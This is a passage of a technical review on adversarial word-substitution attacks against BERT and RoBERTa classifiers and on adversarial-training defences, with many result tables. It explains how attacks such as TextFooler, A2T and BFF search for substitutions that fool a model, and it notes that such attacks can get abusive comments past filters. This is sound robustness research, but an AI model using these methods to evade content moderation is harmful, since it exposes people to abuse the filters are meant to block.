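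An attack usually replaces several words, and Hauser and colleagues call it valid only if every replacement is. If a share q of substitutions is valid and a share p(i) of attacks changes exactly i words, they estimate the share of valid attacks as

$$P(\text{valid}) \approx \sum_i p(i)\, q^i$$

With q at 0.24, a TextFooler attack that changes one word has a 24% chance of being valid. The chance falls to 5.8% with two words, 1.4% with three, and less than 0.1% with five. Averaged over all of each method's attacks, the chance is about 4% for TextFooler and about 1% for BAE.

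Raising q to the power i assumes that the substitutions in a text are valid or invalid independently of each other. But some texts probably offer good synonyms for several words and others for hardly any. If so, the formula underestimates the share of valid attacks. In the extreme case, where either all the substitutions in a text are valid or none are, an attack with three changes would have a 24% chance of being valid instead of 1.4%. Hauser and colleagues argue that their estimate is if anything too high, because a reader who accepts each of several changes separately may still reject them together. Both effects are plausible, and their data can't show which is larger. But even at 24%, about three quarters of TextFooler's successes would be invalid. The claim that most of these attacks change the meaning is therefore much more certain than the 96% figure.

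The ratings also depend on how the question is worded. In a trial run, many workers accepted "good" and "bad" as interchangeable, apparently because both fit the same sentences. Hauser and colleagues then clarified the instructions and added test pairs to catch careless answers.

A separate experiment supports their view of the attacks that rely on language models. They required every substitute to have a similarity of at least 0.5 to the word it replaced, the minimum TextFooler already used. On Yelp, this cut BERT-Attack's success rate from 93.5% to 49.5% and BAE's from 31.5% to 0.4%, so nearly all of BAE's successes had depended on words that weren't even loosely synonymous.

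### How robust BERT is

Hauser and colleagues conclude from this that BERT is much more robust than papers on attacks suggest. Part of their argument is that TextFooler has a flaw. It compares each new version of the text with the previous version instead of the original, so many small changes can add up to a large one without any of them exceeding the limit. The table shows what happened when they corrected this flaw and then raised the limits.

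| TextFooler's success against BERT | AG News | Yelp |
|---|---|---|
| As published | 85.0% | 90.5% |
| Same limits, always compared with the original text | 25.0% | 49.2% |
| Word similarity 0.7, sentence similarity 0.90 | 11.6% | 25.2% |
| Word similarity 0.8, sentence similarity 0.90 | 7.5% | 11.1% |

Low attack success rates under strict limits don't by themselves show that a classifier is robust, because the limits exclude good substitutions along with bad ones. Hauser and colleagues raise this objection to the limits of 0.9 and 0.98 that Morris and colleagues chose, since their own workers had accepted many substitutions that scored lower.

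When an attack produces an invalid adversarial example, a valid one may still exist for the same text. TextFooler stops at the first substitution it finds that changes the classifier's prediction within its loose limits, so it doesn't go on to look for a better synonym. If only 4% of its successes are valid, it found a valid adversarial example for fewer than 4% of texts. But the stricter attack, which looked only for close substitutes, succeeded on 13.9% of IMDB reviews, and people on average agreed that its changes preserved the meaning.

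A more extensive search finds few additional successful attacks. Under the strict limits, Morris and colleagues' genetic algorithm succeeded on 12.0% of Rotten Tomatoes sentences and the greedy search on 10.6%, although the genetic algorithm used over 160 times as many queries. BERT therefore seems fairly robust to close synonyms, failing on perhaps a tenth of texts. These experiments don't cover rephrased sentences, which can keep the meaning while changing far more words.

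The conclusion is weaker for an attacker who only needs to keep the label. Someone trying to get an insult past a filter does not need it to keep its exact meaning, as long as readers still find it insulting. Asthana and colleagues had five workers label each of 5,581 texts produced by twelve attacks, some of which misspell words instead of replacing them. The original label survived in 48 to 52% of the sentiment texts and about 81% of the abusive ones, both far higher than 1 to 4%. The sentiment figure may be too low, because a review that workers placed exactly at the neutral midpoint counted as having lost its label.

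Word substitutions look like a real danger to abuse filters. TextFooler succeeded in 82 to 98% of its attempts on the three abuse datasets. If its examples kept their label as often as the average, between two thirds and four fifths of its attempts produced a comment that passed the filter but that readers still found abusive. For sentiment, up to half of the labels copied to the altered texts may be wrong or doubtful, which is a risk for anyone who uses attacks to make training data.

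Hauser and colleagues also found that, on Yelp, the words TextFooler removed occurred a median of 4,240 times in the training data, while the words it inserted occurred a median of 19 times. The removed words were most typical of the correct label in 73% of cases, compared with only 45% for the inserted words. So the attack often succeeds by giving BERT a word that is rare in the training data or appears there mainly in reviews with the opposite label. Adding correctly labelled training examples that contain such words could correct this.

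## Yoo and Qi's cheaper attack for training classifiers

To supply such examples, a trainer has to attack thousands of texts, then attack them again as the model changes. TextFooler is slow for this, so Yoo and Qi built a faster attack of the same general kind. They call both the attack and the training method built around it A2T, for "Attacking to Training". The work began as a master's thesis, *Towards Improving Adversarial Robustness of NLP Models*, in which Yoo (2021) complained that recent research on adversarial training for language had mostly treated it as a way to help models generalise, not as a defence against attacks.

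### The training loop

A2T's objective adds a second loss to the ordinary one:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[L(\theta, x, y) + \alpha\, L(\theta, A(\theta, x, y), y)\big]$$

The attack A takes the current model, a text and its label, and returns an altered text. The number α sets the weight of the altered texts, and Yoo and Qi left it at 1 without trying other values.

In practice, only some of the texts get an altered version. The training runs as follows:

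1. The model trains for one epoch, meaning one pass through the data, on the original texts alone.
2. The program shuffles the training texts and attacks them one at a time. It keeps the successes and skips the failures. It stops when the successes equal a share γ of the original data, normally 20%, or when it runs out of texts.
3. The model trains for an epoch on the original texts and the altered ones together.
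4. The program discards the altered texts and repeats steps 2 and 3 twice more, each time attacking the model as it now is.

For IMDB, a γ of 20% means up to 4,000 altered reviews beside the 20,000 originals in each adversarial epoch.

The attack runs between epochs partly because GPU memory is limited. TextFooler's sentence encoder can occupy 9 GB, which leaves too little to train BERT on the same GPU.

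### How the attack chooses words

A2T ranks words by gradient, which saves the query per word that TextFooler spends on deletions. The importance of word i is

$$I(x_i) = \lVert \nabla_{e_i} L(\theta, x, y) \rVert_1$$

Here $e_i$ is the vector that represents the word, and the gradient contains one number for each component of that vector. The L1 norm adds up the absolute values of these numbers. If a word's gradient were (0.3, −0.5, 0.1), its importance would be 0.9. When BERT splits a word into pieces, A2T averages over the pieces.

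The gradient measures how the loss responds to a tiny change in a word's vector, but a substitution changes the vector a lot, so the ranking is only a rough guide. With the adjusted word vectors that A2T also uses, Yoo and colleagues found that gradient ranking beat a random order by only 0.5 to 3.3 percentage points on BERT. With HowNet substitutes on SNLI, it succeeded on 68.4% of texts, compared with 82.6% for a random order. Its advantage over deletion ranking is therefore mostly that it needs very little computation.

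A2T then works down the list with much the same greedy search as TextFooler, except that when several substitutes flip the prediction, A2T returns the most damaging one instead of the one closest to the original.

| | TextFooler | A2T | A2T-MLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking of words | deletion | gradient | gradient |
| Substitutes for each word | 50 nearest adjusted word vectors | 20 nearest adjusted word vectors | 20 proposals from BERT |
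| Minimum word similarity | 0.5 | 0.8 | none |
| Sentence encoder | Universal Sentence Encoder | DistilBERT, minimum similarity 0.9 | DistilBERT, minimum similarity 0.9 |
| Limit on changed words | none | 10% | 10% |

All three attacks also require a substitute to have the same part of speech as the original. DistilBERT is a smaller version of BERT, here trained to judge how similar two sentences are, and it needs about a tenth of the memory of TextFooler's encoder. TextAttack's code for the attack, *A2T*, also allows up to four words to be changed however short the text is, so a 20-word sentence from Rotten Tomatoes can have a fifth of its words replaced despite the 10% limit. On SNLI, the code changes only the second sentence of each pair.

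During training, A2T may query the model at most 200 times per text. Yoo and Qi raised the limit to 2,000 for testing so the attack could search more thoroughly. A deletion-based attack limited to 200 queries would run out before it had ranked the words of a long review.

Yoo and Qi say they based their similarity limits on the recommendations of Morris and colleagues, which were stricter, at 0.9 for words and 0.98 for sentences. The sentence limits aren't directly comparable because they rely on different encoders, but A2T's word limit is looser, and the word limit had the most effect in Morris and colleagues' experiments. A2T fooled a normally trained BERT on 42.9% of IMDB reviews and 53.3% of SNLI pairs, against 13.9% and 7.2% for the stricter TextFooler. Some of the extra successes are probably good substitutions that the stricter limits would have excluded, and others will have changed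 the correct answer. Yoo and Qi report no human ratings of A2T's examples, so the proportions are unknown.

A2T-MLM, the variant in the last column, takes its substitutes from BERT's predictions for a masked word, as BAE does. It has no word-similarity limit to filter out predictions that change the meaning.

### Where the time goes

Yoo and Qi timed attacks against BERT on 1,000 IMDB texts. TextFooler took 17,268 seconds, nearly five hours. TextFooler with gradient ranking took 8,760 seconds, and A2T took 5,988.

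A2T is about 2.9 times as fast as TextFooler, and the new ranking accounts for three quarters of the time saved. Yoo and Qi credit the rest to the lighter sentence encoder. But A2T also tries fewer substitutes for each word, rejects more of them before they reach the classifier, and must stop once it has changed 10% of the words. The timings can't separate the effect of these tighter limits from that of the encoder, so some of the speedup may come from the limits.

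The attack is still slow. At six seconds a text, attacking all 20,000 IMDB training reviews once would take 33 hours on the same equipment, compared with 96 hours for TextFooler. The 200-query limit and the 20% target reduce this time, as does spreading the work over several processors.

### Robustness to the attack used in training

Yoo and Qi trained BERT and RoBERTa on each of four datasets, then ran new attacks on 1,000 test texts. They compared A2T with two ordinary ways of adding training text, neither of which uses the classifier being trained. Back-translation translates a text into German and back into English. SSMBA masks some words and has a language model fill the gaps. Both added about as many new texts as the adversarial training did.

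| Fresh attack | BERT trained with | IMDB | Rotten Tomatoes | Yelp | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2T | original data only | 42.9% | 20.9% | 25.4% | 53.3% |
| A2T | A2T | 12.7% | 13.2% | 11.5% | 15.6% |
| A2T | A2T-MLM | 34.5% | 18.9% | 21.0% | 47.2% |
| A2T | SSMBA | 29.5% | 21.1% | 23.3% | 51.0% |
| A2T | back-translation | 33.1% | 19.2% | 24.0% | 48.3% |
| A2T-MLM | original data only | 76.6% | 37.7% | 47.1% | 77.9% |
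| A2T-MLM | A2T | 61.7% | 33.2% | 42.5% | 76.7% |
| A2T-MLM | A2T-MLM | 48.3% | 24.7% | 27.9% | 37.1% |
| A2T-MLM | SSMBA | 59.6% | 36.2% | 44.8% | 76.9% |
| A2T-MLM | back-translation | 68.8% | 36.3% | 46.8% | 77.3% |

Training on A2T's examples works well against A2T. The test attacks are fresh, so the model can't be succeeding just because it has seen those examples before. RoBERTa improved by similar amounts. But the test attack is the training attack with a larger query limit, and it still ranks words by gradient and searches greedily. A model could become harder for that search to fool and still have some weak points. A slower search, such as beam search, over the same permitted substitutions would show how many remain, but Yoo and Qi didn't run one.

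The protection depends heavily on where the substitute words come from. On SNLI, A2T training cut A2T's success rate by 37.7 points but A2T-MLM's by 1.2. The two attacks differ only in their source of substitutes and the word-similarity limit that goes with it.

Some of the gain on IMDB has little to do with attacks, since SSMBA, one of the ordinary methods, lowered A2T's success rate there by 13.4 points, nearly half the reduction from A2T training. Against A2T-MLM, SSMBA protected BERT slightly better than A2T training did. It protected RoBERTa much better, with the attack succeeding 57.0% of the time after SSMBA and 69.8% after A2T training. This may be because SSMBA's texts, much like A2T-MLM's, contain words filled in by a language model. On the other three datasets, neither ordinary method lowered either attack's success rate against BERT by more than five points, so A2T training's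 advantage against the A2T attack is clearer there.

Before any adversarial training, A2T fools RoBERTa less often than BERT on all four datasets, while A2T-MLM fools it more often. Yoo and Qi suspect that many of A2T-MLM's substitutions change the meaning of the text. RoBERTa, the more capable model, would then correctly change its answer but be counted as fooled, while BERT would miss the change and appear robust. This explanation is plausible, and it would also explain why A2T-MLM training lowered accuracy on ordinary text when A2T training mostly did not. People could test it by relabeling the altered texts.

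### Robustness to other attacks

Yoo and Qi criticise earlier papers for testing their defences against little besides the attack used in training. A defence that works only against that attack is of little use, so Yoo and Qi ran four published attacks: TextFooler, BAE, PWWS and PSO. The table gives their success rates against BERT before and after A2T training.

| Fresh attack | IMDB | Rotten Tomatoes | Yelp | SNLI |
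|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 85.0% → 66.0% | 91.6% → 90.6% | 55.9% → 57.9% | 97.5% → 92.2% |
| BAE | 60.5% → 46.7% | 52.6% → 51.5% | 37.8% → 34.4% | 76.7% → 75.9% |
| PWWS | 87.5% → 70.9% | 82.1% → 80.4% | 67.9% → 65.4% | 98.5% → 97.5% |
| PSO | 43.8% → 16.5% | 81.6% → 73.2% | 40.3% → 26.4% | 92.1% → 89.1% |

Training with A2T works well on IMDB. The four attacks' success rates fall by 19 points on average, even though PWWS and PSO take their substitutes from dictionaries that A2T never uses. On the other three datasets, only PSO's success rate changes much. The success rates of TextFooler, BAE and PWWS fall by an average of 1.6 points, and with 1,000 texts per test, a change of a point or two could easily be chance.

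On SNLI and Rotten Tomatoes, part of the reason may be that many successful attacks change the correct answer, which is easy to do in a short sentence. No training could bring TextFooler's 92.2% success rate on SNLI close to zero without teaching the model some wrong answers.

A query limit may explain why PSO's success rate fell most on the two datasets with long texts. Yoo and Qi limited each of the published attacks to 5,000 queries per text. In Yoo and colleagues' earlier comparison, which set no limit, particle swarm search with HowNet substitutes fooled BERT on 96.6% of Yelp reviews, using an average of about 62,000 queries for each success. With the limit, it fooled the model on only 40.3%, even before adversarial training. An attack that is already running out of queries will fail more often if the training makes it search even a little longer. On Rotten Tomatoes and SNLI, where PSO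 needed an average of about 2,000 and 400 queries, its success rate fell by only 8.4 and 3.0 points. Much of the apparent protection on long reviews may therefore be delay, which helps against an attacker who has to pay for queries but not against one who can keep searching.

Yoo and Qi summarise these tests by saying that training lowered the success rate "in all but five cases". There are 64 cases in all, from four attacks, four datasets, two models and two training methods. These are the exceptions:

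| Attack | Model and training | Dataset | Success rate before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | BERT, A2T | Yelp | 55.9% → 57.9% |
| BAE | RoBERTa, A2T | SNLI | 75.6% → 76.0% |
| TextFooler | BERT, A2T-MLM | IMDB | 85.0% → 88.2% |
| PWWS | BERT, A2T-MLM | Yelp | 67.9% → 72.2% |
| TextFooler | BERT, A2T-MLM | Yelp | 55.9% → 67.7% |

The two increases after A2T training are small enough to ignore, but the remaining increase, of 11.8 points, is not. The count of 59 out of 64 also overstates the results, because it gives a fall from 52.6% to 51.5% the same weight as one from 85.0% to 66.0%.

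A2T-MLM's results are more mixed. Training with it protected models better than A2T in seven of eight comparisons against BAE, which gets its substitutes from the same kind of model. It also protected RoBERTa better against TextFooler on IMDB, where the attack's success rate fell to 72.9%, compared with 82.4% after A2T training. With BERT, however, A2T-MLM training made TextFooler more successful on both sets of long reviews.

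Later researchers have used A2T to test models as well as to train them. *Iron Sharpens Iron* (2025) includes it among the attacks on programs that detect machine-written text. In *On Adversarial Robustness of Language Models in Transfer Learning*, Turbal, Mazur and colleagues (2025) trained BERT on hate speech, then political bias, then gender bias, with or without 10% adversarial examples in the data. The table gives A2T's success rate against the final model.

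| Dataset | Without adversarial examples | With adversarial examples |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 21.6% | 25.3% |
| Political bias | 29.7% | 28.2% |
| Gender bias | 33.1% | 26.4% |

Turbal and colleagues conclude that the adversarial examples made BERT more robust, especially on the first dataset, hate speech. Their figures show the opposite for hate speech and a clear gain only on gender bias. They used half the share of adversarial examples that Yoo and Qi did, so this isn't a replication, but it suggests that the large gains on IMDB may not be typical.

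### Stored examples and fresh attacks

New TextFooler attacks succeeded 66.0% of the time against the IMDB model that classified 93.96% of stored TextFooler examples correctly. The other datasets show the same gap, and on Yelp the training helped on one test but not on the other.

| | Stored TextFooler examples, correct after A2T training | Fresh TextFooler attacks that fail, normal BERT | Fresh TextFooler attacks that fail, after A2T training |
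|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 94.0% | 15.0% | 34.0% |
| Yelp | 87.2% | 44.1% | 42.1% |
| Rotten Tomatoes | 57.6% | 8.4% | 9.4% |
| SNLI | 42.0% | 2.5% | 7.8% |

On Yelp, the training did not help against an attacker who can query the new model. Someone who ran only the stored test would miss this, because the result on that test improved from 0% to 87%.

In *Better Robustness by More Coverage*, Si, Zhang and colleagues (2020) provide the missing comparison, a model with no adversarial training that isn't the one the stored examples were made to fool. They trained BERT on IMDB, attacked it with TextFooler and stored the resulting examples. Then they trained BERT twice more on the same data, changing only the random seed.

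| Accuracy on IMDB | Stored TextFooler examples | Fresh TextFooler attack | Stored PWWS examples | Fresh PWWS attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model originally attacked | 3.5% | 3.5% | 23.4% | 23.4% |
| New seed, first run | 76.6% | 1.6% | 69.9% | 25.6% |
| New seed, second run | 76.2% | 2.5% | 65.8% | 30.1% |

The new models are no more robust than the old one, but they classify three quarters of the stored TextFooler examples correctly. An attack stops as soon as the prediction flips, so most of its examples are presumably just past the attacked model's boundary between positive and negative. Another model's boundary is slightly different, so most of the examples fall on the correct side of it.

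The 94% from A2T training is a gain of about 18 points when measured against 76% instead of zero. That is close to the 19-point drop in the success rate of fresh TextFooler attacks, although the two experiments used different test reviews and the match may be luck. The starting point is lower for single sentences. Si and colleagues found that models trained with new seeds got about 45% of stored TextFooler examples right on SST-2, a set of sentences from film reviews, so adversarial training also accounts for little of the 57.6% on Rotten Tomatoes.

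Comparing models with a fresh attack also requires some care. Each model misclassifies different texts before any attack, so attacking only the texts each model gets right tests the models on slightly different sets. The instructions published with the code, QData's *A2T* (2021), recommend attacking only texts that all the compared models classify correctly.

### How many adversarial examples the training needs

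Yoo and Qi varied γ from 0 to 1 for BERT on IMDB. Producing more adversarial examples didn't reliably make the model more robust, and a γ of 0.2 gave the best result. They conclude that the method is insensitive to γ, so a trainer may as well pick a small value to save time.

This may be because the attack can run out of reviews before it produces as many examples as γ calls for. A2T fools a normal BERT on 42.9% of IMDB test reviews. If training reviews are about as vulnerable, attacking all 20,000 yields roughly 8,600 examples, so every γ above 0.43 produces the same first batch. Later batches are smaller because the model has improved. At the final success rate of 12.7%, attacking every review yields about 2,500 examples, fewer than the 4,000 that even a γ of 0.2 calls for. The 200-query limit during training would lower these numbers further.

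So settings that look very different may have produced similar training data after the first adversarial epoch. The experiment is good evidence that raising γ doesn't help with this attack, but more adversarial examples might still be useful if a stronger attack could find them.

### Sentence vectors and explanations

BERT places a special marker at the start of each text, and its last layer classifies the text from the vector computed for that marker. Yoo and Qi also measured the distance between this vector for an original text and for its altered version. The average distance was smaller after A2T training for all six attacks on all four datasets, which they take as evidence that the model has learned to map the two texts closer together.

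That is what the training should do, but the measurement is weaker evidence than it seems. The altered texts are the same stored examples, and an attack selected each one because it moved a normal BERT's vector far enough to change the prediction. Normal BERT was therefore bound to show a large distance. A BERT trained from a new seed without adversarial training might well show a smaller distance too. It would also help to know the distance between unrelated texts, since a model that drew all its vectors closer together would pass this test without learning anything about synonyms.

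The last claim is that A2T makes models easier to interpret. Yoo and Qi tested this with LIME, a method that explains a single prediction. LIME makes many altered copies of a text, here 1,000, records how the model's confidence changes, and fits a simple linear model that gives every word a weight. If the weights are right, deleting the top words should sharply reduce the model's confidence. The area over the perturbation curve, or AOPC, measures this:

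$$\text{AOPC} = \frac{d_1 + d_2 + \dots + d_K}{K+1}$$

Here $d_k$ is the average drop in the model's confidence in the correct label after deleting the k words that LIME rates most important in a text. Yoo and Qi averaged over 1,000 texts and deleted up to K = 10 words.

| AOPC | IMDB | Rotten Tomatoes | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, original data only | 7.78 | 33.43 | 12.78 |
| BERT, A2T | 10.74 | 34.25 | 13.18 |
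| RoBERTa, original data only | 0.35 | 0.01 | −1.09 |
| RoBERTa, A2T | 0.43 | 0.45 | −1.01 |

A2T raises every score, but only BERT's gain on IMDB is sizeable, and even that gain may not mean what Yoo and Qi say it means. *Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2024) shows that the highest score a model can reach depends on the model as well as on the explanation. In one example, two simple models each add up four inputs with different weights, and the explanation gives the true weights for both. One model scores 0.75 and the other 0.90, only because the second relies mostly on a single input. In tests on real language models, the upper limit averaged 0.3 for one model and 0.8 for another on the same dataset. A2T could therefore have raised BERT's score on IMDB just by making the model depend on fewer words. Ruling that out would require rescaling each score between the lowest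 and highest values possible for that model, as Edin and colleagues propose.

The RoBERTa scores are hard to believe. Rotten Tomatoes texts are single sentences, yet a score of 0.01 means that deleting up to ten of the words ranked most important made practically no difference to RoBERTa's confidence. On Yelp, the deletions raised its confidence. Yoo and Qi suggest that RoBERTa might be less interpretable than BERT. A fault in how LIME or the deletion step handled RoBERTa's text seems more likely, particularly as the BERT model trained with back-translation also scored close to zero on Rotten Tomatoes (0.39), while the other four BERT models scored between 32 and 35.

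## Making adversarial examples once, every epoch or at every step

A2T attacks the model again before each adversarial epoch. Most earlier work attacked a model once and then trained a new one on the resulting adversarial examples. An attack searches for the weaknesses of one particular model, and training changes the model, so older examples can become less useful. If the model already classifies an altered text correctly and confidently, that text produces almost no loss, and training on it barely changes the model.

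Stored adversarial examples can become easy before adversarial training begins. Si and colleagues found in *Better Robustness by More Coverage* that retraining BERT with a new random seed was enough for it to classify most stored IMDB examples correctly. Adding such examples to the training data therefore mostly adds texts that the new model would have got right anyway. Repeating the same examples may also do harm. In *Exploring Robust Overfitting for Pre-trained Language Models*, Zhu and Rao (2023) found that the loss on attacked test texts rises as adversarial training continues, and they attribute this to the model memorising its adversarial training data.

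### Three schedules and their cost

Offline training attacks once:

1. Train a model on the original texts.
2. Attack it on every training text and store the altered versions.
3. Train a new model on the original and stored texts together.

Per-epoch training is the loop that A2T uses, with new altered texts for each adversarial epoch.

Online training attacks at every learning step:

1. Draw two small batches of original texts.
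2. Attack the current model on the second batch.
3. Take one learning step on the first batch and the altered second batch, then return to step 1.

Suppose there are 20,000 training texts, an attack takes 100 queries, and adversarial training lasts three epochs.

| Schedule | Attacks | Queries to the model | Training between the attack and the use of its example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline | 20,000 | 2 million | up to three epochs of a different model |
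| Per epoch | 60,000 | 6 million | up to one epoch |
| Online | 60,000 | 6 million | none |

Ordinary training for three epochs takes only 60,000 forward passes and as many backward passes, so the attacks account for most of the computation on every schedule. Online training needs no more queries than per-epoch training if both attack every text, but it changes the model after every batch, so only the attacks within a batch can run in parallel. In per-epoch training, the model stays fixed between epochs, so all 20,000 attacks can be divided among the available processors. A per-epoch trainer can also stop the attacks once there are enough altered texts, as Yoo and Qi do. If half the attacks succeed, collecting 4,000 altered texts takes 8,000 attacks per epoch, or 2.4 million queries in all.

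### Ivgi and Berant's comparison

Ivgi and Berant (2021) compared offline and online training on three tasks in *Achieving Model Robustness through Discrete Adversarial Training*. They trained BERT on two sentiment tasks, SST-2 and IMDB, and RoBERTa-large on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about Wikipedia paragraphs. On BoolQ, the attacks changed only the paragraph and kept any content word that also appeared in the question.

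All the attacks took synonyms from the same dictionary and could change at most 10% of the words. A substitute had to keep the part of speech, keep the meaning close to the original as measured by a sentence encoder, and not make the text much less probable under GPT-2, an older language model. These rules allowed about 28 versions of an average SST-2 text and around 10⁶⁴ of an IMDB review. Ivgi and Berant had graduate students label original and attacked texts to check whether the attacks had changed the correct answers. The students' accuracy was 2 to 3 points lower on the attacked sentiment texts and 5.5 points lower on BoolQ, so most labels were still right.

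One attack used TextFooler's greedy search, which never undoes a substitution. The other, BFF, was new and can backtrack. It keeps a list of the altered texts it has tried and always continues from the one where the model's confidence in the correct label is lowest, so it returns to an earlier text if a line of substitutions stops helping. In one of Ivgi and Berant's examples, the best first substitution lowers the confidence to 0.60 and the second best to 0.65, but only the second best leads to a successful attack, which BFF can find and greedy search misses. To save queries, BFF first chooses a position and then a word for it, instead of trying every word at every position.

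They also tried random substitution, which adds 1, 4, 8 or 12 randomly chosen permitted versions of each text without querying a model. An online variant, which needs more computation, draws 1,000 random versions at each step and trains on the one that most lowers the model's confidence in the correct answer.

The table gives robust accuracy, the share of texts that a model classifies correctly and that neither BFF nor TextFooler can alter to cause an error in a new attack of up to 2,000 queries. It gives training times as multiples of the time ordinary training takes.

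| Training | SST-2 | IMDB | BoolQ | Time, IMDB | Time, BoolQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original data only | 80.5 | 41.2 | 50.0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 random version per text | 83.5 | 50.3 | 52.2 | 1.5 | 2.1 |
| 4 random versions | 83.6 | 57.0 | 58.4 | 4.5 | 5.1 |
| 8 random versions | 83.3 | 60.9 | 61.3 | 8.0 | 9.3 |
| 12 random versions | 84.2 | 60.1 | 63.0 | 11.5 | 13.2 |
| TextFooler, offline | 83.5 | 49.0 | 61.5 | 56.1 | 8.6 |
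| BFF, offline | 84.6 | 54.3 | 62.3 | 60.0 | 63.2 |
| Worst of 1,000 random versions, online | 84.9 | 68.5 | 66.0 | 249.3 | 280.4 |
| TextFooler, online | 84.0 | 67.4 | 65.3 | 58.0 | 28.1 |
| BFF, online | 85.3 | 78.9 | 68.7 | 270.7 | 215.9 |

Moving BFF from offline to online raised accuracy under attack by 24.6 points on IMDB and 6.4 on BoolQ. On SST-2 the gain was only 0.7 points, about the variation between repeated runs, probably because so few versions of each sentence exist. Ivgi and Berant ran the online methods only once on IMDB and BoolQ because they take so much computation, but repeated runs of the less demanding methods differed by about two points at most, far less than the gain on IMDB. On unaltered text, online BFF was more accurate than ordinary training on IMDB (94.2 against 93.4) and BoolQ (86.5 against 84.5), and 0.2 points less accurate on SST-2.

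Online training also uses more altered texts, because it makes a new version of each text in each of three epochs instead of reusing a single stored version. That explains at most part of the gain. The model trained on 12 random versions of each text had more variety in its training data than the online model but was 18.8 points less robust on IMDB, so attacking the current model evidently matters in itself.

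Online training also helped against a search method that none of the models had trained on. Under a genetic attack, robust accuracy on IMDB was 54.1 for ordinary BERT, 64.1 after offline BFF and 81.9 after online BFF. But the genetic attack chose from the same permitted substitutes as the attack used in training. A2T's protection had depended heavily on the source of the substitute words, and this experiment doesn't test whether online training would reduce that dependence.

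### What random substitution implies for offline results

Ivgi and Berant conclude that training on four to eight random versions of each text works at least as well as using an offline attack and is about ten times faster. Their IMDB results support this, with four random versions beating both offline attacks in less than a tenth of the training time. On BoolQ, eight random versions came close to offline TextFooler but took slightly longer to train. The time saved therefore depends on how long the attack takes to run.

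Random substitution also benefits from numbers, since the offline attacks added only one version per text. A fairer test of the search is to compare one random version with one adversarial version:

| Gain in robust accuracy over ordinary training | SST-2 | IMDB | BoolQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 random version | 3.0 | 9.1 | 2.2 |
| 1 version from TextFooler | 3.0 | 7.8 | 11.5 |
| 1 version from BFF | 4.1 | 13.1 | 12.3 |

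On the sentiment tasks, most or all of the offline gain came from training on substitutes, whether or not they fooled a model. On BoolQ, most of the gain came from searching for substitutes that fooled a model.

Comparing offline adversarial training only with ordinary training can't distinguish these two cases. Attributing a gain to the adversary requires a control that adds the same number of random substitutions from the same source. Yoo and Qi's per-epoch experiments lack this control too. Their alternatives, back-translation and SSMBA, take their new words from elsewhere, so some of A2T's large gain on IMDB might have come simply from training on its synonyms. In practice, it also matters how offline attacks compare with random substitution given the same computing time, and they often do worse.

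### A result against fresher examples

Si and colleagues got the opposite result when they regenerated examples every epoch. Under a fresh PWWS attack on SST-2, RoBERTa's accuracy was 41.9% with examples made once and 28.8% with examples remade each epoch, barely above ordinary RoBERTa's 28.4%. Under TextFooler, the corresponding figures were 16.8% and 7.7%.

Their explanation is that a model still performs poorly in its first epochs, so attacks on it succeed too easily to teach it much. A2T avoids this by starting with an ordinary epoch. But Ivgi and Berant describe no warm-up, and their online models were still the most robust. Repetition may also matter, because a model trained on stored examples sees the same ones every epoch, whereas it sees each fresh example only once. Neither group tested these explanations separately. Since online training also gained little on SST-2 in Ivgi and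 Berant's experiment, the case for fresh examples is much stronger for long texts than for single sentences.

### Mixing examples to cover more ground

An attack supplies a few altered texts out of an enormous number. Si and colleagues' own method, AMDA, stretches a stored set further by blending examples. It draws two training texts, original or adversarial, and mixes both their vectors and their labels:

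$$\hat{x} = \lambda x_i + (1-\lambda)x_j, \qquad \hat{y} = \lambda y_i + (1-\lambda)y_j$$

AMDA mixes the vectors at layer 7, 9 or 12 of the network, chosen at random, and λ is a random number between 0 and 1. If λ is 0.7, mixing a positive review with a negative one gives a point labelled "70% positive, 30% negative". The model trains on these points as well as on the texts themselves. One version of AMDA mixes the vectors of all the words, and another mixes only the vector of the marker that BERT uses for classification. The table shows results for the second version on IMDB, trained with adversarial examples from the same attack used in the test.

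| Accuracy under a fresh attack | BERT, PWWS | BERT, TextFooler | RoBERTa, PWWS | RoBERTa, TextFooler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original data only | 24.2 | 1.6 | 28.1 | 6.4 |
| Stored adversarial examples | 25.8 | 3.1 | 24.8 | 12.5 |
| Mixing only | 32.0 | 2.7 | 41.4 | 22.3 |
| Both (AMDA) | 60.9 | 17.4 | 55.1 | 49.2 |

Offline examples alone did little here and AMDA did far better, but an independent test was less favourable to AMDA. In *Searching for an Effective Defender*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2021) gave the attacker and the defender different sources of synonyms, since a real attacker doesn't reveal which words it will use. Under a fresh TextFooler attack on IMDB, BERT scored 10.3% after ordinary training and 19.0% with either plain adversarial examples or AMDA. On AG News, it scored 38.6% with plain adversarial examples and 37.5% with AMDA. AMDA's mixing seems to add little when the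 attacker's synonyms differ from those used in training.

*Adapters Mixup (2024)* moves the mixing from examples to adapters, small sets of extra weights that a trainer adds to a fixed pretrained model.

### Reweighting ordinary texts

Gao, Dou and colleagues (2023), in *DSRM*, dispense with attacks during training. Their method changes how much each original text counts. For each batch, it

1. gives all texts equal weight and takes a trial learning step on a copy of the model;
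2. measures the copy's loss on texts held out from training;
3. calculates how each training text's weight affects that loss, and shifts the weights in the direction that raises it;
4. takes the real learning step with the new weights.

An epoch on IMDB took 1,013 seconds, compared with 371 for ordinary training. The gains under fresh attacks were large. QNLI, in the table, is the task of deciding whether a sentence contains the answer to a question.

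| BERT, ordinary training → DSRM | Ordinary texts | Fresh TextFooler attack |
|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 93.1 → 91.5 | 5.7 → 32.8 |
| QNLI | 90.6 → 90.1 | 5.8 → 27.6 |
| IMDB | 92.1 → 93.4 | 10.3 → 56.3 |
| AG News | 93.9 → 93.5 | 28.6 → 62.9 |

The theory behind the method doesn't fully explain these results. Gao and colleagues reason that if an attacker can move each input only a short distance, the whole distribution of inputs moves only a short distance too. The worst loss over all nearby distributions is therefore at least as high as the worst loss under attack, so training can minimise that upper bound instead. But the nearby distributions can contain altered inputs, whereas the practical algorithm only reweights original ones. If a model has almost no loss on any original text, reweighting can't reveal that one synonym would fool it. The guarantee therefore doesn't apply to the algorithm,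 and the only evidence for DSRM is the attack results.

### When a fresh attack fails for the wrong reason

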